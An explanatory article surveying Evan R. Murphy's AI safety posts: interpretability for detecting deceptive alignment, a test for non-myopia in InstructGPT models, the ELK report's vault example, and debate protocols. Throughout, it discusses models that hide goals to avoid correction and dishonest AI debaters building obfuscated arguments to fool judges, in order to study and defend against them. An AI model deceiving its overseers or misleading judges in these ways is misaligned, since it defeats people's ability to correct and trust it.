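# Evan R. Murphy's writing on AI safety at LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

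## Who is Evan R. Murphy, and what does he think interpretability can do?

Evan R. Murphy is an AI safety researcher in Vancouver, Canada, who came to the field from software engineering and now works mainly on the technical side of AI governance. Since January 2022 he has posted on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical work.

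Murphy spent eleven years as a software engineer at Google and various startups before moving into AI safety. He began alignment research independently, and his longest piece of writing, from May 2022, started as his capstone project for an introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals. In a September 2025 copy of his Alignment Forum profile, he still described his work as self-funded. The profile, whose list of projects he last updated in February 2025, lists him as a technical researcher at the AI Security Initiative, part of UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and a board member of the nonprofit AI Governance & Safety Canada. He has served on that board since at least 2023, when the nonprofit announced that he would stay on. There is little newer information about his work. Tech Policy Press lists him as a non-resident research fellow at the Berkeley initiative, and in an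 undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum he wrote that he was considering a move into fundraising or donor advising.

His list of LessWrong posts had 14 items in April 2026: ten from 2022, one from 2023 and three from 2025. Several are linkposts, which mainly point to a document published elsewhere, often with a short comment. One of the three from 2025 is the page that collects his brief notes, and another presents a recorded talk. His main interpretability post takes 59 minutes to read by the site's estimate, and no other item takes more than ten. He gives many of his opinions in comments on other people's posts, with less argument than an essay would have, and these comments are often old.

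### The vocabulary

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Misalignment is harm from an AI that pursues goals nobody intended, as distinct from misuse, which is harm from people who use an AI for bad ends.

Developers train a model by adjusting it until it scores well on a numerical objective, and this can go wrong in two places. Outer alignment is the task of choosing an objective that captures what people want. Inner alignment is the task of getting the trained model to pursue that objective rather than some other goal that also earned good scores in training. Murphy worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model holds other goals but behaves well in training to avoid correction.

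A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards whole answers that people rate highly. A myopic system doesn't plan beyond its present step or episode of training. When Murphy calls a language model myopic, he means that it chooses each token only to minimise its loss (its prediction error) on that token, and never accepts a higher loss on one token for a better result later. Myopia matters to safety because deceptive alignment requires a model to plan ahead, behaving well now so that it can defect after release, and a myopic model doesn't plan ahead.

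Three more terms concern supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to truthfully report the information it has, even where humans cannot check. In debate, a human judges arguments between AIs. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a human with AI helpers trains a stronger AI, and the process repeats.

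Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the computations the network performs, using its activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it processes an input.

### Seven best cases

In February 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked which kinds of alignment research could make good use of a lot of money and talent. He wanted work that bears on the hardest parts of the problem and that newcomers can pick up without adopting an unusual worldview. Murphy answered with the sequence *Interpretability Research for the Most Important Century*. In its two posts, both from 12 May 2022, he argues that interpretability meets the first condition. He left the second for a later post, which he never added to the sequence.

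Murphy borrowed a four-part division from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger: outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness (whether a leading developer could use the method without losing its lead) and performance competitiveness (whether the resulting system would do the jobs people want done). He called inner alignment the hardest of the four. In 2020 Hubinger had reviewed 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. By Murphy's reading, existing technology could not confidently secure inner alignment for any of them, and all 11 relied on some way of looking inside the model. Murphy had once thought interpretability secondary because it can't align anything by itself, but this pattern changed his mind. It is decent evidence, though it comes from one survey by a researcher who had helped introduce the idea of inner alignment.

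He then imagined seven research outcomes and asked what each would do for the four parts:

1. full understanding of any neural network;
2. reliable detection of models that run their own internal search toward a goal, with a precise reading of that goal;
3. reliable lie detection;
4. reliable verification of myopia;
5. locating a model's beliefs about what it has observed;
6. detecting whether a model contains a model of humans;
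7. identifying whether a model believes it is in training or in deployment.

The third scenario shows how the leverage is supposed to work. Suppose two copies of a model debate the question "what is the first debater's goal?" while a perfect lie detector watches. A myopic debater wants only to win this debate, a lie would lose it, and so it answers truthfully. Copies with long-term goals might both decline to answer, but since a myopic model would have answered, the silence gives them away. One tool has now produced a test for myopia and, for myopic models, a solution to ELK. Each scenario feeds others in this fashion, and most of the benefit arrives through inner alignment: once developers can check for hidden goals, methods with attractive objectives become usable. (Murphy has also proposed steering public grants to interpretability, and he remarked in connection with his own later experiment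 that its tools could not yet settle whether a model plans ahead.)

Murphy's best-case analysis describes what success would be worth without estimating how likely it is. The method is also biased, because he dropped the outcomes from which he saw no direct path to solving alignment, so the seven that remained were bound to look powerful. He didn't put other research directions through the same exercise, so the sequence can't be used to rank interpretability against them. He also pointed out that even with a perfect detector, developers might train and discard model after model without ever getting one that passes.

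Murphy listed reasons for and against expecting interpretability to succeed. Researchers can see every weight in a network and feed it any input they like, which neuroscientists could never do with a brain. Kevin Meng and colleagues had also located and edited individual facts inside a language model in 2022. On the other side, Murphy noted that a lie detector that works 99% of the time may not be good enough when the stakes are extreme, and that a capable model might scramble its own activity to keep people from reading it. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had also proved in 2022 that, for some kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. When Anthropic researchers later reported "defection probes", simple classifiers that read a model's activations to tell whether it is about to misbehave, Murphy called the work "a really important breakthrough" and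 asked whether it also solved Goldwasser's problem.

As of April 2026 neither post in the sequence had drawn a single comment on LessWrong.

### A shared geometry?

Three years later he returned to the subject with a question. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text. The numbers place the text at a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, where texts with similar meanings are close together. Each model arranges its space differently, so one model's embeddings can't be used directly in another's. A translation between the two is easy to learn from texts that both models have embedded. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned one without any shared texts.

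Their method, vec2vec, takes embeddings of a million passages from one model and of a million different passages from the other. A small adapter network *A*₁ maps the first model's embeddings into a common space, a shared network *T* processes them, and a second adapter *B*₂ maps the result into the other model's space. The translation is the composition *B*₂ ∘ *T* ∘ *A*₁, with a matching composition for the opposite direction. Discriminator networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool them. That alone would make the translated embeddings resemble the target model's embeddings as a group, but it could still map a text about cookery to where the target model puts texts about tax law. So the training adds three constraints: an embedding mapped into the common space and straight back must come out unchanged, an embedding translated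 into the other model's space and back must also come out unchanged, and texts whose embeddings are close together before translation must stay close afterward.

For one pair of models with different architectures, the correct target was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated embedding 99% of the time. Without translation, the correct target ranked around 4,169th on average, about what chance would give. Translation worked less well on text that differed from the Wikipedia-based training data. On medical records, the share of exact matches ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models. Translation into and out of CLIP, a model trained partly on images, was much weaker.

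Jha and colleagues focused on security, because someone who stole a database of embeddings could recover much of the documents' content. On 26 May 2025, Murphy asked on LessWrong whether the paper also had major implications for interpretability. He thought a structure common to all large language models should help people understand their internals, but added that he might be misunderstanding what kind of pattern the method translates.

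In the main reply, a commenter raised this same issue. The paper deals with document embeddings, the final summary a model outputs for a whole text, whereas interpretability studies the activations in the middle of the computation. The commenter still expected the method to carry over and urged somebody to test it. If it did, researchers could find a circuit in one model and then look for its counterpart in another. They could also translate activations from model A to model B and back, and whatever got lost would point to a concept that A has and B lacks. Another commenter was less optimistic, because embeddings also carry traces unrelated to meaning, such as how often particular tokens occur, and a translator could get good results from those.

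As of December 2026, nobody seems to have run the proposed test, at least not with the unpaired method. The closest follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), replaced the adversarial training with a linear map that is close to a plain rotation, and matched or beat the original with 60,000 samples instead of two million. That makes the common structure look simpler than the original suggested, but Dar used the same text encoders.

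The missing test matters less for interpretability than it first appears. Unlike a thief, who has to work without matched examples, a researcher who holds both models can run the same prompt through each and get as many pairs as she likes. Answering Murphy's question requires evidence that activations have a common structure, which paired experiments can help test.

Some of them are encouraging. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained translators for 42 pairings of seven models on about a thousand conversations. They then transferred two working tools between models: a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) for hallucinations, and a steering vector (a direction added to the activations to change behaviour). Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*,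 computed for each word the internal direction that most raises a model's tendency to produce it. (This is Ross Murphy of University College London, not Evan R. Murphy.) They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, where it kept 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. Rotations can't stretch or bend anything, so this is fairly strong evidence that the two models arrange their concepts in a similar shape.

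Others found much less. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that control the language of a model's answers between two sizes of Google's Gemma, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others. In *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a small experiment by a newcomer to the field, a topic classifier transferred from one Llama model to a larger one scored 97%, close to the 98.6% of a classifier built for the larger model. A classifier transferred between Gemma and Qwen, which come from different companies, scored 71%, where guessing gives 50%. The models in that experiment had only one to three billion parameters, and Sudakov's had at most eight billion.

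Researchers also disagree about how to measure convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the usual similarity scores for model width and for the practice of reporting the best-matching pair of layers. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared, though items still had similar sets of near neighbours across models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can cause this disappearance, so the question remains open.

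So Murphy's hunch has held up in part, and best for models of the same family. A translation can reduce the work of reusing an explanation, but somebody still has to find the explanation first.

### The sceptics, and where the field went

The introduction to Murphy's 2022 sequence named Neel Nanda's long list of ways interpretability might help as one of its forerunners. Nanda now heads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind. In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, criticized that list in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that auditing a model for deception with interpretability was out of reach, that it offered little insight into future systems, and that other safeguards against deception seemed more workable. Murphy's method had set these issues aside, so Segerie could accept every benefit in the seven scenarios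 and still advise young researchers to work on something else.

Nanda had come to expect less of interpretability by May 2025, the month Murphy asked his question about embeddings. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* he argued that neither interpretability nor any rival approach was on course for highly reliable detection. The tools make errors, and a search that finds no deception doesn't prove there is none. He still wanted interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Murphy had recognised the difficulty in 2022, with his 99% lie detector, but several of his scenarios have "reliable" in their titles and are much weaker without that assumption. The third assumes a detector that is right every time.

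Some people remained hopeful about interpretability, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has argued for investing heavily in it. Two of his reasons are not in Murphy's sequence. The law requires explanations for some automated decisions, and biologists would like to understand the patterns that AI finds in proteins and DNA.

Anthropic has also introduced the natural language autoencoder, a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, which tests whether the description captured it. The LessWrong post *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* used a linear map to pass one model's internal features to a describer built for a different model, and the descriptions reliably matched what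 the features meant. If that generalises, a few good describers could serve many models. This work is also about the closest so far to the use of shared structure that Murphy was asking about.

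## What did his experiment on planning ahead in language models show?

Murphy and Megan Kinniment found that some fine-tuned language models avoid toxic answers even when told to choose at random, but reported that they couldn't tell whether the models did this by planning ahead. They published the results on 5 December 2022 in *Steering Behaviour: Testing for (Non-)Myopia in Language Models*. A reliable check that a model is myopic was one of the seven outcomes Murphy had imagined in May 2022. Interpretability tools couldn't yet provide one, so later that year he looked for evidence in models' outputs instead. Kinniment, whose forum profile gives her employer as ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, did most of the experimental design. Murphy did most of the implementation and writing.

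### What they were looking for

Murphy and Kinniment counted a model as non-myopic only if it would accept a higher loss on the next token to get a lower total loss over several tokens. A myopic model may still take later tokens into account if that helps it predict the next one. Much of the argument in the comments came from readers who understood "myopic" differently.

Murphy and Kinniment cared about non-myopia because of deceptive alignment. A deceptive model would try to pass any test for deception, so Hubinger had suggested checking for a simpler property that has to appear first, and non-myopia looked like a good candidate. They also worried that if training punishes false statements more than evasive ones, a model that looks ahead might learn to be vague or to avoid hard technical questions altogether.

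They expected non-myopia from some kinds of training but not from others. A base model such as GPT-3 learns from text that people have already written. At each position it is scored on the probability it gave to the actual next token, and its predictions never change the text that follows. In RLHF, the model writes its own answer, and a score for the whole answer adjusts the probability of every token in it. This can reward looking ahead, because an early token that tends to lead to a good ending becomes more likely, even if it was a poor choice by itself.

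### The test and its result

A typical prompt asked the model to choose one of two answers at random. Answer A was an insult followed by conspiracy theories, and answer B was a friendly offer to help. The prompt ended with "Answer:", and the experimenters recorded only the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Both labels are neutral, so a model that followed the instruction would give them equal probability. A model that looked ahead might avoid "A" because it would then have to write the insult and conspiracy theories.

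The experimenters measured the log-odds difference, which is the logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's. In an invented example, the helpful answer is B, and the model gives "B" a probability of 60% and "A" 30%. The difference in favour of the helpful answer is ln(0.60/0.30) ≈ 0.69. Some of that may be bias towards the letter B, so the experimenters also swapped the answers. If the model now gives "A" (the helpful one) 50% and "B" 40%, the difference is ln(0.50/0.40) ≈ 0.22. The average of the two differences is 0.46, or odds of about 1.6 to 1 for the helpful answer. If only the letter affected the model's choice, the differences would be +0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero.

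Murphy and Kinniment ran 1,088 test prompts and 1,122 control prompts, which lacked the contrast between a toxic and a helpful answer. Three of four InstructGPT models (versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions) steered noticeably toward the helpful answer, while none of the base GPT-3 models did. On the control prompts, the InstructGPT models stayed close to even odds.

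The sample was smaller than it looks, because the prompts came from about 32 sets of answers slotted into about 25 templates. Murphy and his coauthors advised readers to imagine somewhat wider error bars. They also couldn't explain why all four InstructGPT models averaged slightly below the expected value of zero on the control prompts. Still, the base models are a useful comparison, and it seems safe to conclude that the extra training produced the bias.

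### Why they withdrew the first interpretation

The two originally meant this as a test for non-myopia, and in October they entered it in the Inverse Scaling Prize contest as "non_myopic_steering". They later noticed that a myopic model could give the same result. The toxic text is already in the prompt, right beside the letter A, so a model could learn to give a low probability to any token near toxic text and avoid "A" without predicting anything beyond it. Choosing "A" also does not require the model to write anything toxic, since the single letter is a complete answer. They concluded that only sophisticated mechanistic interpretability could establish which rule the models were using.

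There was a second problem, which the post covers in a footnote. Most of the InstructGPT models they tested had never received RLHF. In the comments collected on his Alignment Forum profile, Murphy can be seen asking which OpenAI models used the real method, and then answering himself from an index that OpenAI published in late November 2022. Most of the tested models had learned from a method called FeedME. OpenAI fine-tuned them to imitate answers written by people, along with model-written answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. (OpenAI didn't say how it had trained the smallest one, text-ada-001.)

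This matters because imitation is still next-token prediction, on better text, and it can produce steering by itself. Suppose a base model starts half its answers with "A" and half with "B", and raters, who see how each answer turns out, give top marks to 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. If only the top-rated answers are kept, 90% of them start with "B". A model that imitates them will start with "B" 90% of the time, without ever having to accept a worse score on one token for the sake of another.

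Murphy and Kinniment were already working on a follow-up. It would compare the original prompts, where just "A" is a reasonable reply, with prompts that imply the model will repeat the whole answer. One of these describes a coin flip, tells the model to say the toxic answer in full if the coin lands tails and the helpful one if it lands heads, and stops just before the result. A model that only associates certain labels with nearby toxic text should steer about equally on both kinds of prompt, while one that looks ahead should steer more when the toxic words are likely to follow. Murphy and Kinniment would also read the longer completions to check whether the models repeated the answers.

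The design removes the first problem but not the second. If "tails" leads to a paragraph of abuse, raters who reject toxic answers will reject more of the answers that begin with "tails". A model that only imitates the remaining answers could therefore show the same gap that was meant to be evidence of non-myopia. The follow-up would be more informative on models trained with true RLHF, though a commenter pointed out a difficulty there too.

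Murphy promised results in the post, but his list of LessWrong posts contained none as of April 2026. The next item on the list after the experiment is a March 2023 linkpost about Steven Pinker's views on ChatGPT.

### The dispute over the definition

Gwern, an independent writer on AI, thought a simpler example could show that language models aren't myopic. To choose between "a" and "an", a writer has to know the next word. When Gwern gave base GPT-3 a description of an orange predator from India, "a" was more likely than "an", as in "a tiger". For a clever orange ape from Indonesia, the split was 55 to 45 between "a" and "an". Gwern estimated that a model that ignored the coming noun would have chosen "a" about 95% of the time in both cases. He had expected "an" to be much more likely for the orangutan, and blamed the result on all the people who write "a orangutan". He admitted that his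 two prompts differed in other ways that might have influenced the choice of article.

Murphy accepted this as evidence that GPT-3 infers later tokens. But the inference helps the model predict "an", and he saw no sign that the model would sacrifice accuracy on "an" to do better on "orangutan". He thought such a model could plausibly be free of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as power and their own survival, but he said it might still simulate a character who has that tendency. Kinniment replied more bluntly that Gwern's definitions were not the ones in the post. Murphy and Kinniment were right under the post's definitions, and Gwern's example shows only that a myopic model can still look quite far ahead.

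Another commenter argued that for a model trained on prediction, the distinction disappears. A proper loss is a score whose expected value is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities, and the usual logarithmic loss is one. Take a text of two tokens, *X*₁ and *X*₂, with true probabilities *P*, and a model that assigns probabilities *q*. Its expected loss on the pair is

*L* = −E[log *q*(*X*₁)] − E[log *q*(*X*₂ | *X*₁)]

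The first term is lowest when *q*(*x*₁) = *P*(*x*₁), and the second when *q*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) = *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁). In training, the *X*₁ in the second term comes from the text, not the model, so changing the first prediction doesn't affect the second term. A greedy model that minimises each term separately therefore ends up with the same probabilities as a far-sighted one that minimises the sum.

In an invented example, a common token comes first 90% of the time and a rare one 10%. The common token has 100 equally likely continuations, each with a loss of ln 100 ≈ 4.61, while the rare one has a single continuation with zero loss. A model that gives the true probabilities has an expected loss of 0.33 on the first token and 0.9 × 4.61 ≈ 4.14 on the second. If it shifts to 50–50 to make the second token easier to predict, its first loss rises to 0.69, and its second is still 4.14 because the text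 hasn't changed. But if the model had to continue from its own choices, the shift would reduce the second loss to 0.5 × 4.61 ≈ 2.30, which would far outweigh the increase in the first. Murphy and Kinniment expected non-myopia in that situation.

Their post had proposed a test on the same principle. In its example, the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data, and only one of those times is it followed by an odd symbol and then a long string of the letter "a". A myopic model should rarely predict the symbol, but a model that favored tokens that make later text easier to predict might predict it often. (The post gives the symbol's true probability as 0.1%, but one in 10,000 is 0.01%.) The authors would have been surprised to see GPT-3 fail this test, for the reason given in the derivation.

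The derivation assumes that the model has enough capacity to get every probability exactly right, which real models lack. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a later LessWrong post whose author wrote most of the text with GPT-4, explains what changes without that assumption. A transformer, the standard design for language models, reuses its computation from earlier tokens when it predicts later ones. Training adjusts that computation to improve both the earlier and later predictions, so the model may lose a little accuracy on an easy token while it prepares for a hard one. In informal experiments, the author blocked this effect in models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Performance fell by almost nothing in the smallest model and by more in larger ones.

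Read literally, Murphy and Kinniment's definition counts this as non-myopia, because the model has a higher loss now in exchange for a lower total loss. But it has little to do with deception, since the model is dividing its computation between current and later predictions and has no incentive to pick a token that makes the following text easier to predict. The later post calls this lack of incentive "consequence-blindness" and argues that ordinary pretraining encourages it, at least when the training text comes from people and not from other models. Murphy probably wanted to test for consequence-blindness, since a deceptive model has to choose its behaviour for its consequences.

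The most damaging objection came from a commenter who described three ways to get a model that avoids offensive answers:

1. put an instruction at the top of the prompt saying that the AI never says anything offensive;
2. fine-tune a model to imitate one that has this instruction, and then leave the instruction out;
3. use reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of each conversation for staying inoffensive.

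In all three cases, the model avoids a neutral first token when offensive text would naturally follow it, and this bias should be stronger if the model expects to repeat the whole answer. The commenter thought either all three cases were myopic or none were.

Murphy agreed about the behaviour but not about the cause. He called the first model myopic because the instruction in its prompt accounts for the bias. Whether the second was myopic depended on whether its imitation training worked token by token or on longer completions, and he leaned toward longer completions. He thought the third was more likely non-myopic, because its training had scored whole answers and he couldn't think of a myopic rule that would give the same result. He admitted this was "not an ideal way" to check, and hoped careful experiments would provide some evidence sooner than interpretability could.

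His reply is consistent, but if the same outputs count as myopic after one kind of training and non-myopic after another, then the training history determines the classification and the prompts add little. Murphy's inference also rests on his failure to find a myopic explanation after what he described as a few hours of thought, and he had already missed one in the first experiment. He did invite others to look for counterexamples.

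Several readers also doubted that this mattered for safety. The same commenter would not have put this type of myopia among the top five risk factors for deceptive alignment, and Murphy said he would respond later. Another called it "a compelling metaphor" and brought up beam search, a way of generating text that keeps several possible continuations and picks the one with the best total score. Beam search removes nearly all short-sightedness within a sentence, but hardly anyone would expect it to make a model more or less aligned. Murphy and Kinniment replied that they weren't sure they understood and asked for more detail.

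Murphy gave his best defence, borrowed from Hubinger, to a reader who wanted to reserve the word for planning across separate episodes of training. Deception does require planning across episodes, but once a model plans several steps ahead, it is hard to tell whether the plan stops at the end of the episode. It should be easier to check that the model doesn't plan over several steps at all. This is a reasonable argument for a strict standard, but useful models plan within an answer all the time, so a test that flags all such planning would flag nearly all of them.

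### Planning inside language models since 2025

Researchers can now look inside a model for plans that never appear in its text, unlike the plans many models write out in their visible reasoning. The best-known result is from a 2025 Anthropic study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, on which Hanna and Ameisen (2026) based their approach in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet whose first line described someone seeing a carrot and having to grab it. It ended the second line with "rabbit", and an internal feature for "rabbit" was active before it wrote that line. When the researchers altered such features, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

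Hanna and Ameisen turned this into a two-part definition. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a lead-in that suits it. They tested Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on what is essentially Gwern's example: "Someone who handles financial records is", where the article should be "an" because the coming word is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off its features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an", and in models that had got the article wrong, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely. So Gwern was right that a language model can work out the noun first, and these results are much better evidence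 for it than his two prompts.

The same models planned much less in poetry. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) showed that researchers can easily mistake stored information for a plan. They tested three families of open models on rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the second line began. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. If the model was using the information at the line break, its second line should switch to the new rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched up to 63% of the time, and five attention heads (the components that move information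 between positions) accounted for about 90% of that effect. In every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, the swap had almost no effect. Those models used the last word of the first line when they needed a rhyme. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a margin of error from 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other models is large.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar standard. A feature counts as planning only if it encodes a later token and influences that token, and it should also affect the words in between.

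These results show that some models not only represent later words but also use those representations to choose earlier ones. But they don't meet Murphy's definition of non-myopia. "An" is the best prediction before "accountant". A poet who has "rabbit" in mind will choose words that lead up to it, and a model that imitates poets lowers its loss by doing the same. None of this work measures whether a model made a sacrifice, meaning that it gave an early token a worse probability than it could have in order to gain something later.

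A LessWrong author suggested a more direct test in November 2023. The model plays a prisoner's dilemma against its future self, in which cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it at the next step. Developers would first fine-tune the model to maximize only its present reward. If it cooperated anyway, it would be making the kind of sacrifice Murphy had in mind. A reader objected that the model might only be imitating people who plan ahead, and the author suggested running the game in an invented language so that the model would have nobody to imitate.

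## How does he judge alignment methods and the laboratories?

In his August 2022 post *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, Murphy argued that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had rejected debate and IDA because they might require too many resources, which he considered a surprisingly weak reason. The Alignment Research Center published the report, which made ELK a well-known problem.

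### The vault and the reporter

The report's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI model called the predictor takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record afterward. The system searches many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people like best. People can't follow the more complicated plans, so one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera may look as good on video as one that stops the thief.

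To predict the faked picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a "reporter", a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. One translates the predictor's own representation of events into an answer, while the other gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers when the vault's AI does something that would fool the person.

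Debate and IDA are a possible remedy. AI assistants could teach people enough to label harder cases correctly, and those labels would expose the second reporter. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that the assistants would be honest, and still found a counterexample. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which automatically adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, while people and their assistants learn by something more like science, in steps they understand. Gradient descent may reach some knowledge with far fewer resources. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computing power to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. People with roughly the same resources as the predictor would then understand less than it had learned. A reporter limited to their improved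 understanding would pass every test and still miss tampering that relied on physics nobody understood.

### Is it only a matter of cost?

Murphy had expected the report to give a game-theoretic proof that debate and IDA were fatally flawed, but found only that they might need a lot of computing power. He replied that a well-designed system would use enough of it to make the reporter robust. Alternatively, developers could use debate to train the vault's AI itself, with AIs arguing over proposed actions and a human choosing between them. He also thought cost was an odd concern for someone with a diamond to protect. In a comic scene at a yacht party, an owner admits that his cheap vault has lost the diamond, and his friends remind him that he laughed at paying five times more for the debate-based model. The exercise raised Murphy's opinion of both methods. He granted that cost could matter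 a great deal in a race between laboratories, and guessed that this was the report's concern.

His guess was correct. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works regardless of how the predictor reasons, and that adds little to the cost of training, so that nobody has an economic reason to use the dangerous version. The cost matters even to the diamond's owner, because robbers have no reason to pay extra for an AI that humans can supervise. A footnote in the report already acknowledges that training by debate could produce an aligned AI to run the vault. But that AI would be limited to what debate can teach or verify, and the counterexample is about what is lost because of that limit.

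It is also hard to tell how much computing power is enough. In the counterexample, the bad reporter answers every training question correctly as far as people and their assistants can tell. An owner who pays five times the normal price sees the same perfect record as one who pays double, and neither can tell whether it was enough. Murphy might have done better to attack the premise that gradient descent outpaces science. The report calls this premise only plausible and acknowledges that a good argument against it would defeat the counterexample.

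He also wrote that cost was the main published concern he could find. The report had set other objections aside to focus on this one. A footnote points to several of the others, including the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Christiano had helped identify.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error, without either side knowing where the error was.

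They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be hard to factor. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number isn't prime. The dishonest one picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one claim is false, but a debater who could always tell which one could use that ability to find the factors. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. A judge who spot-checks either argument will almost always find nothing wrong. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. But in their physics debates, they saw no reliable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

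An honest debater with unlimited computing power would factor the number and win, but no realistic amount would be enough. This undermines Murphy's distinction between a fatal flaw and a heavy resource requirement. Barnes and Christiano thought the same limit might apply to IDA.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has since offered a partial solution, a protocol that avoids the problem when an argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the supporting claims don't overturn the conclusion. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer could argue formally that a debate-trained system is safe. One step claims that debate on a limited computing budget gives nearly the same answers as working through the whole argument would, and obfuscated arguments are the main threat to that step.

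*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gave a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and a debater called Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. If her opponent, Bob, picks a paper at random from the two-thirds she listed, the chance that she misdescribed it is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single error would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets him win outright by showing that her argument is too fragile.

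Alice and Bob can then break the chosen paper's claim into smaller claims, and so on through *d* levels, until a human can judge the last one directly. Bob catches a lie with probability at least ρ^(−*d*), where ρ measures how fragile each step is (here ρ = 4). With three levels of 99 claims each, a complete check would cover 99³ = 970,299 claims. Bob's chance of catching a lie in a single debate is at least 1/64, so 300 repetitions would catch Alice about 99% of the time.

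The restriction is that a fragile argument loses even when it is true. A long proof is fragile if every step has to be right, and Barnes and Christiano had found that honest arguments often have this form. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box it can only query.

### What happened when people tried debate

Nobody can yet test how well humans supervise a superhuman AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that researchers imitate the gap in ability between the judge and the AI by hiding information from the judge or by using a weaker AI as the judge. The weaker AI may follow arguments too poorly for the results to show much about human judges.

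Human and AI judges do seem to behave differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over little-known scientific and technological developments. The human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic, chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer instead, accuracy didn't improve. The gain from debate is real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

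*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One AI proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Further rounds of rebuttal made no difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added mathematics problems and reported that even the better judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, probably because they mostly accepted its verdict without checking it. A commenter objected that this wasn't really debate, since the critic was free to agree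 with the proposer, and the authors accepted that their version wasn't adversarial.

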